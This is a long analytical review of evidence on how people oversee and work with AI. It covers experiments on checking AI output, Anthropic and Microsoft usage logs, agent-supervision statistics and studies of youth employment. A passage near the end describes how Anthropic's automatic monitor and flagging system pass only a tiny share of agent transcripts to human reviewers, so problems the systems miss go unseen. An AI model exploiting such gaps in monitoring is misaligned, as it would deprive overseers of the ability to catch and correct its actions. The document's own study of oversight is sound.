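HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports on a July 2026 version of the paper, which has a new subtitle and the same 16% relative fall in the subgroup (7 points out of 44). That version appears to rest on the same experiment, so it is not a replication. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) and O'Donnell both report that managers caught 18% fewer errors, without mentioning that the figure comes from a subgroup. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who include the study's researchers, add that treating AI as an employee can erode professional identity and trust. In the March draft, the evidence for this claim comes from survey correlations, and the experiment found no effect of the label on worries about job security.

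### A required procedure for pairs

Companies can also prescribe how people should work with AI. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested a joint procedure and a form of training on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap during a training day. The researchers all work for Microsoft, and all participants could use its AI assistant, Copilot.

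In the first task, pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half of the 194 pairs worked however they liked. The other half had to meet by video, discuss the plan aloud, and then ask Copilot to write a first draft from the transcript.

Pairs required to follow the procedure produced fewer and worse documents than pairs free to work without it. Of the 97 pairs in each group, 71 of those required to follow the procedure produced a document, compared with 93 of the free pairs. An AI grader gave the free pairs an average of 15.6 points out of 22 and the other pairs 10.7.

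The procedure may not explain the whole gap. All the free pairs worked in the morning and all the others in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that, to explain the gap, tiredness would need to have about three times the largest effect found in research on time of day, but they can't rule out other differences between the sessions, such as network problems. The grader also preferred longer documents, and the free pairs wrote more. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3.

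Of the 62 pairs with a document and a usable account of how they had worked, 23 couldn't carry out the procedure because they never managed to meet. Failed meetings can't easily explain the low scores, because pairs who followed the procedure as intended averaged 12.5 points, about the same as those who never met (12.3). The free pairs in this comparison averaged 17.2. These groups formed by circumstance, so the comparison is only suggestive.

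A more likely problem is that the procedure had Copilot write the first draft, though it had little information about the company. The plan had to name specific systems, data or people, or give figures. An employee who mentioned "the returns data" in conversation might know which database that meant, but Copilot had only the transcript. As in the experiments on ideas, it mattered whether the person or the AI led each step.

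Pairs who followed the procedure rated their experience about the same as the free pairs did, averaging 3.50 against 3.38 on a five-point scale covering productivity, smooth collaboration and confidence in the result. The difference could be due to chance, and a company that evaluated the procedure with a satisfaction survey would not have detected a problem.

### Training people to treat AI as a partner

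Employees in the afternoon group then had training that presented AI as a "thought partner", compared it to a smart intern and had them practise improving its answers through conversation. The morning group learned about Copilot's features and how to write basic prompts. Everyone then worked alone on a response to three concerns about AI: privacy, job losses and energy use.

The average scores, 18.1 out of 20 after the partnership training and 17.3 after the standard training, did not differ significantly (p = 0.22). But 68% of the documents got full marks, which left little room for a difference to appear. Farach and colleagues then compared the share of documents with full marks, which was 77% in the partnership group and 62% in the standard group (p = 0.022). They chose this measure after seeing how many documents had reached the maximum, and they call the result exploratory.

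It also leaves out people who handed in nothing. Only 87 of the 194 employees in the partnership group submitted a document, compared with 123 of the 194 in the standard group. Among everyone assigned to each training, 35% of the partnership group and 39% of the standard group wrote a perfect document. The partnership group's advantage disappears, and it may have arisen only because less motivated or less able employees in that group had already left.

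The experiment also has a problem with carry-over, meaning that the effects of one task last into the next. Everyone who received the partnership training had first gone through the required procedure, which had apparently put people off. After the first task, the partnership group's beliefs about working with AI were about a third of a standard deviation less favourable than the other group's. Their beliefs then improved more over the second task.

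Farach and colleagues first measured employees' beliefs about AI after the first task, so recovery from a frustrating task could look like a gain from the training. Suppose two employees both begin the day rating AI at 4 out of 5. One has a frustrating first task and drops to 3.6, but by evening both rate it 4 again. The frustrated employee appears to have gained 0.4 points from the training, though it did nothing. When the researchers adjusted for the lower starting level, no significant effect on beliefs remained. To separate the two interventions, they would have needed four groups, combining each way of doing the first task with each kind of training.

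Neither task contained planted errors, so the experiment can't show whether the procedure or the training helped people catch Copilot's mistakes. A well-rated plan could still include a false claim from Copilot that nobody had checked.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing is a more direct attempt to improve checking. It means designing software so that people have to think before they can accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and pauses in diagnosis for the same purpose. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI recommendations in three ways:

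- **Answer first.** People give their own answer, then see the AI's and may change their mind.
- **Wait.** The AI's answer appears only after a delay.
- **Ask.** The AI's answer appears only if the person requests it.

According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cognitive forcing reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations did. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people found the most effective versions the most frustrating.

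Less overreliance doesn't guarantee better decisions, so measuring only overreliance can make a drop in accuracy look like a success. The invented reviewer from the accuracy condition corrects 40% of an AI's errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers. With a 90% accurate AI, the pair is right 89.5% of the time. If answering first made the reviewer more independent, they might correct 60% of the errors but also spoil 8% of the correct answers. Per 1,000 answers, they would then fix 60 errors instead of 40 but spoil 72 correct answers instead of 45, and accuracy would fall to 88.8%.

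The answer-first version also records what people would have chosen without the AI, which most of the pooled experiments did not. But an employer has to hide the person's answer from the AI, or the AI may repeat it.

For judgment calls, having people answer before they see the AI's answer might leave much of its influence in place, since analysts in the farm trial often switched sides even after committing to one. But the analysts chose when to give their view, so the trial isn't a fair test of the method.

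Cognitive forcing doesn't always work, even for questions with right answers. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. If that holds at work, the method helps least with the people who most need prompting to think.

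Making checking easier may be an alternative to making acceptance harder. In five studies with 731 people, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This fits the incentive models, in which people stop checking once it takes more effort than it is worth. For example, verifying an explanation of how an AI chose a supplier may take as long as comparing the suppliers again, while checking a linked insurance certificate takes seconds. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a question-answering study by Kim and colleagues in which overreliance was lower when a language model listed its sources.

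### Questions about an AI's plan

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most of this research used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. Generative AI, however, often produces a long draft, and asking people to write their own version first would remove much of the reason for using it. Many AI tools now show a plan of the steps they propose to take, and Ghosh and colleagues instead had people answer short questions about that plan before reviewing the draft.

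The experiment randomly assigned 214 people doing writing tasks with AI to one of four versions. The first asked them to identify a plan's hidden assumptions, the second asked how the result would change if a key step were different, the third asked both kinds of question, and the fourth asked none. In one task, people used AI to analyse a long set of product reviews. A plan to rank complaints by frequency would assume that common complaints matter most, which could bury a single report of a battery catching fire.

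Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental effort, but people thought the what-if questions were more helpful. Asking both kinds didn't help further and may have done harm, perhaps because people tired of them. As in the farm trial and at Gap, how people felt about the arrangement was a poor guide to how well it worked. A company that let its staff choose between the two kinds of question would probably end up with the less effective one.

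Questions about assumptions also look promising for judgment calls, because an AI's assumptions often reflect priorities it hasn't stated. An analyst in the farm trial who had to list the plan's assumptions might have noticed that the agent intended to count every farm equally. But the experiment measured whether people accepted flawed work, not whether they replaced a defensible choice with their own.

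### Presenting the case for each option

An AI could also present the evidence for and against each option without recommending one, leaving the choice to the person. Miller proposed this in 2023 as "evaluative AI". Its main appeal is that people would hear more than one side. The farm trial researchers likewise suggested agents that argue both sides, but didn't test one. So far, the arguments for the idea are stronger than the experimental results.

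An agent that argues both sides could still steer people by presenting one option first or arguing for it better. Researchers could measure the effect of order with a coin toss, as in the farm trial. Even a small effect would matter if every analyst in a company saw the options in the same order.

The method suits judgment calls better than factual questions. If a supplier's insurance has lapsed, a persuasive case that it is still valid can only mislead. The method also takes time. For the four analytical decisions in the farm trial, analysts would have had to read eight arguments instead of four, and some would presumably have gone back to asking the agent for a recommendation.

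### The power to overrule

All these designs assume that people can reject the AI's answer. In an experiment with 161 people, Frank Ma, Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong tested when to give people that power. The University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024) gives the title of their paper as "Incentive Contracts and the Timing to Introduce Flexibility on Employee Learning". According to HCAMag's *AI made better with a human touch*, participants repeatedly looked for a solution to a problem and could either use an AI tool's output or override it and rely on what they had learned in earlier rounds.

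People who could override the AI from the start were more motivated and learned more about the task than those who got that power later. The benefit was greatest when their pay depended on results. This agrees with the model by Athey, Bryan and Gans, in which authority gives an employee a reason to look for information. Ma gives the example of a bank employee who knows something about a mortgage applicant that is missing from the system's data.

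The result concerns learning and motivation. The university doesn't report the size of the effects or how many of the AI's errors people caught. In the comparison it describes, everyone eventually received the power to overrule the AI, so employers can learn more from the experiment about when to grant that power than about whether to grant it.

Permission to depart from an AI's advice may mean little if people are penalized for using it. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes an experiment in which managers gave lower bonuses to people who went against an AI's advice, even when those people had worked harder and made a better decision.

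A simple calculation shows how this could suppress good judgment. Suppose an employee earns $100 for a correct answer to a yes-or-no question and thinks the AI is wrong with probability q. Without a penalty, overruling pays if q is above 0.5. If the manager takes away $40 whenever the employee overrules the AI, it pays only if

100q − 40 > 100(1 − q),

which means that q must be above 0.7. An employee who thinks the AI is probably wrong, with 65% confidence, would still approve its answer. The records would show agreement, and the company might take this as evidence that the AI was reliable.

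### Costs, acceptance and testing at work

The experiments measured different outcomes, so no ranking of the designs by errors caught is possible.

| Arrangement | Effect on checking | Time or effort | Acceptance | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI employee" label | None overall; 7 points fewer errors caught in firms with AI on the chart | Time fixed at 20 minutes; more requests for review in those firms | More managers comfortable managing an AI employee; no more eager to adopt AI | Online, with working managers |
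| Required joint procedure | Not measured; documents were worse | Fewer pairs finished in 30 minutes | Rated about the same as free use | At Gap, on a training day |
| Partnership training | Not measured; no reliable gain in quality | Fewer people submitted a document | No reliable change in beliefs | At Gap, on a training day |
| Answer first, wait or ask | Less overreliance in 2021; no benefit in violence-risk decisions | Adds a step to every decision | Most effective versions liked least | Experiments on single decisions |
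| Questions about a plan's assumptions | Less overreliance | No added mental effort | What-if questions seemed more helpful to users | Online |
| Early power to overrule | Not reported; people learned more | Not reported | Higher motivation | Online |

Only the Gap experiment took place inside a company, and it lasted a day. The managers who reviewed ALEX-3's documents did a familiar kind of work, but for an imaginary employer and with no consequences for missing an error. None of the experiments followed people through weeks of ordinary work, when a reviewer might learn to type any answer to get past the prompt.

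The time added by answering first depends on how often a company requires it. Suppose that assessing a supplier's bid takes ten minutes unaided, and reading the AI's assessment takes two. Requiring a person's own answer for every bid would raise the total from two minutes to twelve, which is longer than working without the AI. Requiring it for a random tenth of the bids would raise the average to only three minutes. The other nine tenths would get no direct protection, but the company would learn how often its staff disagree with the AI before seeing its answer, and how often they then switch to its answer.

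## Usage and employment records: telling a co-creator from a replacement

Few of the experiments covered months or years of ordinary work, but AI companies and payroll processors keep records that do. Researchers use conversation logs to estimate how often AI acts as a co-creator, and payroll records to look for workers it has replaced. The two kinds of record can support different conclusions even when both are accurate, as in the earlier example of the two vacant analyst posts.

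### Five types of conversation

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use the company's Claude models. Claude classifies each conversation in a large anonymised sample as one of five types, which Anthropic groups into automation and augmentation.

| Type | Group | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | Translating a contract |
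| Feedback loop | Automation | Claude does the task and the user reacts briefly to the result | Editing an email, then making it more casual |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and Claude refine the work together | Reworking a negotiation plan over several rounds |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user asks for an explanation | Asking what a delivery term means |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user has Claude check or improve existing work | Checking a cost calculation |

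Anthropic (2026) compared three samples of chats in the Index's January report. The August figures for the two groups can be calculated from the changes it reported for November.

| Share of chats | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| of which directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |

In January 2026, Anthropic concluded that the underlying trend was still towards automation, but that the August figure had exaggerated its speed. Three samples are limited evidence for that conclusion, and by February augmentation had risen slightly, to 53%, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

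The totals also depend on how the classifier separates feedback loops, which count as automation, from task iteration, which counts as augmentation. Anthropic gives asking for a more casual email as an example of a feedback loop, but it also found that words such as "edit", "rewrite" and "revise" were typical of task iteration. Subtracting directive chats from all automation leaves about 13% of November chats as feedback loops. If a slightly different classifier had counted half of these as task iteration, augmentation would have been about 58% instead of 52%, a bigger difference than the change since August.

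In the March report, Anthropic (2026) classed 42% of the February chats as personal and 12% as coursework, so fewer than half were for work. The 53% therefore includes chats about sports results and home maintenance.

A change in the mix of tasks can also look like a change in how people work. Suppose that 40 of 100 chats are about coding, and users automate 60% of those and 40% of the rest. The automation share is then 48%. If half of the coding chats move to another product, the share among the remaining 80 chats drops to 45%, although nobody has changed their habits. Some coding did move out of Claude's chat product in this period. But Anthropic found that the shift towards augmentation between August and November occurred across many kinds of work, so the move can't explain all of the shift.

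More experienced users seem to collaborate more with AI. Anthropic found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier iterated more and used directive requests less than newer users. This contradicted the company's earlier guess that sophisticated users would automate more. The experienced users' conversations also succeeded more often, by about 4 percentage points after adjusting for task, model, country and type of use. However, the sample did not include people who had tried Claude and given up, and Claude itself judged whether a conversation had succeeded.

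### Business use through the programming interface

Companies can also build Claude into their own software through a programming interface (API). These requests often come from a program instead of a person typing. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of this business use was automation, compared with about 50% of chats.

The share fell sharply by February 2026, according to the March report, but two details suggest that businesses had not put people back in the process. Requests to draft cold sales emails and requests to monitor financial markets each at least doubled their share of the traffic, and Anthropic presents both as signs of automation. A growing part of the traffic also came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which splits one job into many small requests that the classifier labels separately. PPC Land attributes the fall to this change in what the classifier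 was counting.

Anthropic also says augmentation rose only slightly in this traffic. If automation fell sharply, a larger share of requests must have fitted neither category. A request to read one file in the middle of a two-hour coding job is hard to classify as either automation or augmentation.

The newest report gives no overall share for automation. In June, Anthropic (2026) said that chat transcripts no longer capture how people use AI, since an agent now carries out long tasks in many sessions. It had Claude rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much people left to the AI's judgment in each session. Sessions in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than those in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more on the same tasks. To produce a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds,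 while the median Claude Code session took a single human prompt.

A transcript can't show how much thought went into a prompt. One writer might paste in a finished argument and detailed notes, while another might give only a topic. Either writer might then spend an afternoon rewriting the draft in a word processor, and the transcript wouldn't include those changes.

### What the user wants and what the AI does

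In *Working with AI: Measuring the Occupational Implications of Generative AI*, Microsoft researchers Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 conversations that people had with the company's Copilot in 2024. They used a standard US list of work activities to describe both the work the user was trying to get done and what the AI did. They did this instead of classifying each conversation as either automation or augmentation. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, but the AI is training someone to use it. In 40% of conversations, the two descriptions had no activity in common.

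Here is a hypothetical exchange to classify under both schemes. A procurement manager pastes in three bids and asks which is best. The AI ranks Supplier A first. The manager tells it to weigh delivery record more heavily than price, and it then ranks Supplier B first. The manager asks for a memo recommending B, and the conversation ends.

Anthropic's classifier assigns only one type. It could reasonably label this task iteration, a form of augmentation, because the manager changed the criteria and the result. It could also label it a feedback loop, a form of automation, because the AI did all the comparing and writing while the manager gave one instruction. Under Microsoft's scheme, the AI's actions match the manager's goals of evaluating bids and preparing a report, so the AI performed the work the manager wanted done.

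If the manager had only asked how to compare a bid in euros with bids in dollars, then done the comparison in a spreadsheet, both schemes would indicate assistance. Anthropic's would record learning, and Microsoft's would record a person evaluating bids and an AI explaining a method. If the manager had instead pasted in the bids and accepted the answer, as the self-automators at BCG did with their data, Anthropic's scheme would record a directive conversation, and Microsoft's would record the same activity as both the user's goal and the AI's action.

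Microsoft's scheme better distinguishes the parts of an occupation's work that an AI performs from those it only helps with. But neither scheme gives any special weight to the manager's one instruction in the exchange about the three bids, even though it decided which supplier won. Tomlinson and colleagues also warn against inferring job losses or higher wages directly from their data, since these depend on what employers do with the technology.

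### How people supervise agents

An agent's log can show the conversation, whether the user had to approve each action, and whether they stopped the agent partway. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of Claude Code up to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%.

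Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is everything the agent does between one prompt and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when needed.

This is plausible, but the higher interruption rate is weaker evidence of careful oversight than it seems. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, so they have less need to interrupt. Once they turn approvals off, interrupting is the only way to stop it before it finishes. Users also interrupted for different reasons. Claude's analysis of 500,000 interruptions attributed 32% to missing technical context or corrections and 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to go on alone.

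Interruption rates are also fairly low over a whole session. If interruptions are equally likely in each turn of a typical four-turn session, an experienced user interrupts at least once in about 31% of sessions (1 − 0.91⁴) and a new user in about 19%. We can't tell from these rates whether users who didn't interrupt read the finished work closely or at all.

Step-by-step supervision was less common on harder tasks. In the API traffic, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of actions in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The drop is unsurprising because approving hundreds of steps is impractical, but a bad early choice in a complex task can affect far more of the result. Some companies may have had people review the work later, which would not appear in these records.

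The agent can also involve the person in decisions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This gives the user a real decision, but the agent has selected the options and decided that this choice was worth asking about.

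In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a classifier listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered the approach and what would count as finished, while execution decisions covered the choice of files, code and commands. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

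This looks like Licklider's division of labour, but it is hard to reconcile with the farm trial, which also used Claude Code. In that trial, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the agent's lean shifted analysts' choices by 72 percentage points on planning decisions such as what to measure and which farms to include. Both results can be correct, because the classifier works from the transcript. If Claude recommends yield per hectare and the user replies "yes, use that", a classifier could credit the decision to the user for approving it or to Claude for suggesting it. Only a comparison like the coin toss can show whether the user would have chosen differently with another agent.

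The count also gives every decision the same weight. If a user chose a dashboard's colours and layout while Claude chose which customers to leave out of the data, the user would get credit for most of the decisions despite having little influence over what the dashboard showed.

The study does provide good evidence that people can delegate a lot and still know the task well. Each prompt from users rated as experts at the task led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for novices. The experts' sessions also reached verified success, which required evidence such as a passed test, about twice as often. An expert can hand over a long stretch of work because they have said precisely what they want. Counting only the agent's actions would make it look as if the experts had given up the most control.

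### Research that AI leads

AI companies are among the heaviest users of agents and have begun publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes three measures: how much research and development AI performs, how well people can oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026.

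IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the company reached this figure. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. One instance of Claude researched how people did each kind of task and how much AI took part. A separate instance then rated the task on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

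Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and none of the work was fully autonomous. So in about two thirds of it, Claude collaborated without leading. The share Claude led rose sharply from less than 1% in February, but a scale with few levels can exaggerate gradual change. If many tasks were just short of the boundary between collaborating and leading in February, a modest improvement in the agents could have moved them all past it by August.

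Work that Claude leads counts as automation, but it is less clear who chose it. A researcher may decide to test one theory and drop another, then leave every step of the test to Claude. Running the test would count as AI-led, though the researcher made the most important choice.

Anthropic also used two instances of its own model, Claude, as researcher and rater. If Claude tends to overstate AI's part in a project, both instances are likely to make the same error. The company plans to let independent evaluators work inside it and monitor such figures. A related outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on extensive internal access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so readers can see the main conclusions but can't check most of the reasons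 for them. METR adds that much of this evidence allowed several interpretations.

The oversight figures show that little of the agents' activity reaches a person. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. It passes the 50 or so with the highest priority to human reviewers, or one in 2,000 of those flagged. This may be a sensible use of people's time if the automatic systems rank the transcripts well, but a problem the systems miss would probably never reach a reviewer.

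OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finished the research tasks that staff had given them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code for running models.

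OpenAI's 46% is a success rate for tasks that people chose to give to agents, so the two companies' figures don't show that AI does 26% of the research at Anthropic and 46% at OpenAI. If researchers gave agents half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, a 46% success rate would mean that agents completed 23% of all such tasks alone. The success rate could also fall while AI did more of the research, if people grew more confident and delegated harder work.

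In an earlier post from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. This claim is about formal authority, and the task figures neither support nor contradict it, because an agent that ran the experiments and summarised the results would influence those judgments without making them.

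### More agents, fewer juniors

Anthropic has also published data on how its own employees work and whom it hires, so the two can be compared. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. Individual employees also produced more as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase did not come only from hiring better people.

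These employees build tools to track what their agents are doing, but even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at the company come from agents waiting for a person. When agents are waiting, every minute of checking holds up more work, which gives people a reason to approve things quickly. Aghion and Tirole predicted the same for a superior with too many subordinates.

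Over the same period, junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, and hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgment. A log of an experienced engineer directing ten agents would look like augmentation, but it would leave out a graduate who might have done some of that work.

A smaller share of junior employees doesn't have to mean fewer of them. If a growing company went from hiring 30 juniors among 100 people to hiring 40 among 200, their share would fall from 30% to 20% while their number rose. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, because it makes the tool, has grown very fast and can attract experienced people. Wilmers and colleagues present it as a possible leading indicator for other companies. In the interviews behind Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at some other companies describe a similar pattern of few layoffs but less hiring.

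### Young workers on American payrolls

Payroll data from many employers can show whether this is a wider pattern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed monthly records of millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how much of their work AI can do and compared employment in each age group from before ChatGPT's release into 2025.

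Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The young workers' relative decline was 16% in the November 2025 version of the paper, up from 13% in the August version. This decline is measured against employment of young people in the least exposed occupations, so it can be larger than the share of jobs lost. For example, if employment of young people rose from 100 to 106 in the least exposed occupations and fell from 100 to 89 in the most exposed, the relative decline would be 1 − 89/106, or 16%, although young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by only 11%.

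The economists then used the Economic Index to group occupations by how people used Claude for each occupation's typical tasks. Young people's employment fell in the occupations with the most automating use, but not in the same way in those with the most augmenting use. This difference has no obvious explanation if AI's role in conversations doesn't affect hiring.

Comparing the employment data with the Index provides the best evidence so far that jobs are affected differently when AI is a co-creator than when it is a replacement, but both sources have weaknesses. The employment data come from American companies, while the Index covers Claude users worldwide, including students and hobbyists. An occupation counts as automating if many people handed its typical tasks to Claude, even if no employer did. And as the email example showed, a small change in the classifier could move some occupations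 from one group to the other.

Something other than AI may also have reduced hiring. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before the decline began, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing occupations within the same company in the same month, so a cut to all of a company's hiring because of expensive borrowing wouldn't affect the comparison. They also found the pattern when they left out technology firms. But a company under financial pressure might stop hiring junior programmers first and keep hiring junior care staff for reasons unrelated to AI, and this would appear in the within-company comparison as an effect of exposure to AI.

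The timing is also a difficulty, because the models of 2023 were much weaker than those of 2025 and many companies had barely begun to use them. Employers might have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve, in which case AI caused some of the decline before it had taken over any tasks. Payroll records can't show whether a company no longer needs a junior analyst or only expects not to need one.

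### No visible effect in Denmark

Danish data led to a different conclusion. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect, including accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours. Unlike the American study, theirs recorded who used a chatbot and whose employer encouraged it.

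The Danish study found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour Danish working week. Even if an employer could use all the time saved, it would take a department of about 33 people to free up one full-time post.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The Danish result on earnings and hours covers only people who have a job, so it misses graduates who never get one. The American study looked for this group and found a decline in employment among the youngest workers but little sign of a decline in pay. If AI mainly reduces hiring, existing workers could keep their hours and wages for years while new entrants struggle to find work.

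Danish employers may also have behaved differently from American ones, and the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before agents could take on tasks lasting several hours. The 3% saving comes from chatbots that people consulted now and then, so it may not hold for companies where agents work six times as many hours as the staff do. The Danish study is still a useful warning against treating exposure as impact, because the workers it followed had highly exposed jobs and their pay did not measurably change.

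### Call centres: one payroll figure, two explanations

Customer support is a simple example of how usage and payroll records fit together. The support staff in the earlier study resolved 15% more issues an hour with an AI assistant but still handled the conversations, so at the task level the AI augmented their work.

Payroll records might show that call centres employed 5% fewer people a few years after introducing AI. That figure alone wouldn't show whether AI was helping the staff or answering customers in their place.

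If s is the increase in issues resolved per hour and g the growth in the number of issues that people handle, the staff hours needed change by

(1 + g)/(1 + s) − 1.

If every call centre gave its staff an assistant with the 15% gain and the number of issues grew by 9%, staff hours would fall by about 5% (1.09/1.15 ≈ 0.95). Staff hours would also fall by 5% if nobody got an assistant, the number of issues stayed the same, and a chatbot resolved 5% of them without a person. The payroll would be the same in both cases, but a log would show pure augmentation in the first and pure automation in the chatbot's conversations in the second.

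By the same formula, augmentation eliminates no jobs if demand grows enough. The company would need as many staff as before if better service led customers to raise 15% more issues, or if lower costs let it win 15% more clients. Such growth is easier to imagine for software or legal advice, where people might buy much more at a lower price, than for calls about a missing parcel.

A 5% fall might also have nothing to do with AI. Companies have long been moving support to websites and apps, and a weak economy can reduce the number of calls.

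Researchers would need usage and employment records from the same companies to separate these possibilities. A company could introduce an assistant in some support teams before others, in random order, and count for each team the issues AI resolved alone, the issues staff resolved with its help, and the people hired or not replaced. If jobs disappeared only where the assistant worked alone, AI taking over tasks from staff would explain the loss. If jobs also disappeared in teams where staff handled every conversation, the assistant would have reduced hiring while still being a co-creator for the staff who remained.

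## Surveys and interviews: what workers and managers report

Surveys and interviews can record what people think of working with AI, which usage logs and payroll records leave out. If a manager approves the supplier that an AI ranked first, the log can't show whether the manager wanted a bigger part in the choice, believed they had one, or had already compared the bids on paper. But surveys and interviews often blur three questions: how much control people want, how much they think they have, and what they say they do. One person's answers to these questions can suggest different levels of control. An accountant may want AI to process the invoices, believe that the decision to pay is still theirs, and say that they stopped reading the invoices months ago.

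### How much control people want

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on a computer. After a short spoken interview about their job, workers rated only tasks they knew. They rated how much they would want an AI to do each task if it could do it completely, and placed the task on the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement. Fifty-two AI experts used the same scale to rate what the AI of early 2025 made possible. The table applies each level to a procurement manager comparing bids.

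| Level | Definition | Comparing bids |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles the task alone | The AI compares the bids and sends the result |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input to perform at its best | The manager answers one question about delivery dates |
| H3 | Person and AI are equal partners and do better than either alone | The AI scores the bids, and the manager corrects the scores from experience with the suppliers |
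| H4 | The AI needs human input to complete the task | The AI can't finish until the manager has judged which suppliers are reliable |
| H5 | The AI can't function without continuous human involvement | The manager leads the comparison, and the AI looks up figures on request |

The scale measures how much a person contributes, not who decides. At H4, for example, the manager might supply judgments the AI needs but have no say in the final ranking.

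For 46% of the tasks, workers leaned towards handing them to AI, most often to free up time for more valuable work. They were less keen to give up tasks they enjoyed. In arts, design and media, they leaned towards automation for only 17% of tasks. On the Human Agency Scale, workers in 47 of the 104 occupations most often chose H3, an equal partnership with AI. Only editors most often chose H5, where human involvement is essential.

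Workers and experts chose the same level for 27% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement for about 48%, and the experts did for about a quarter. The experts placed 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. They placed only mathematicians and aerospace engineers mostly at H5, and at least the rating for mathematicians is already out of date. The experts also disagreed among themselves, with an agreement score of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

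Shao and colleagues describe the workers' answers as the level of human agency that workers desire. But they asked workers how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A designer who loves drawing but thinks an AI could do it alone should answer 1, while a clerk who dislikes filing but expects the AI to misplace many documents should answer 4 or 5. The answers therefore mix what people want with what they expect AI to get wrong. When workers voiced worries in the spoken interviews, they mentioned unreliable AI about twice as often as losing their jobs (45% against 23%).

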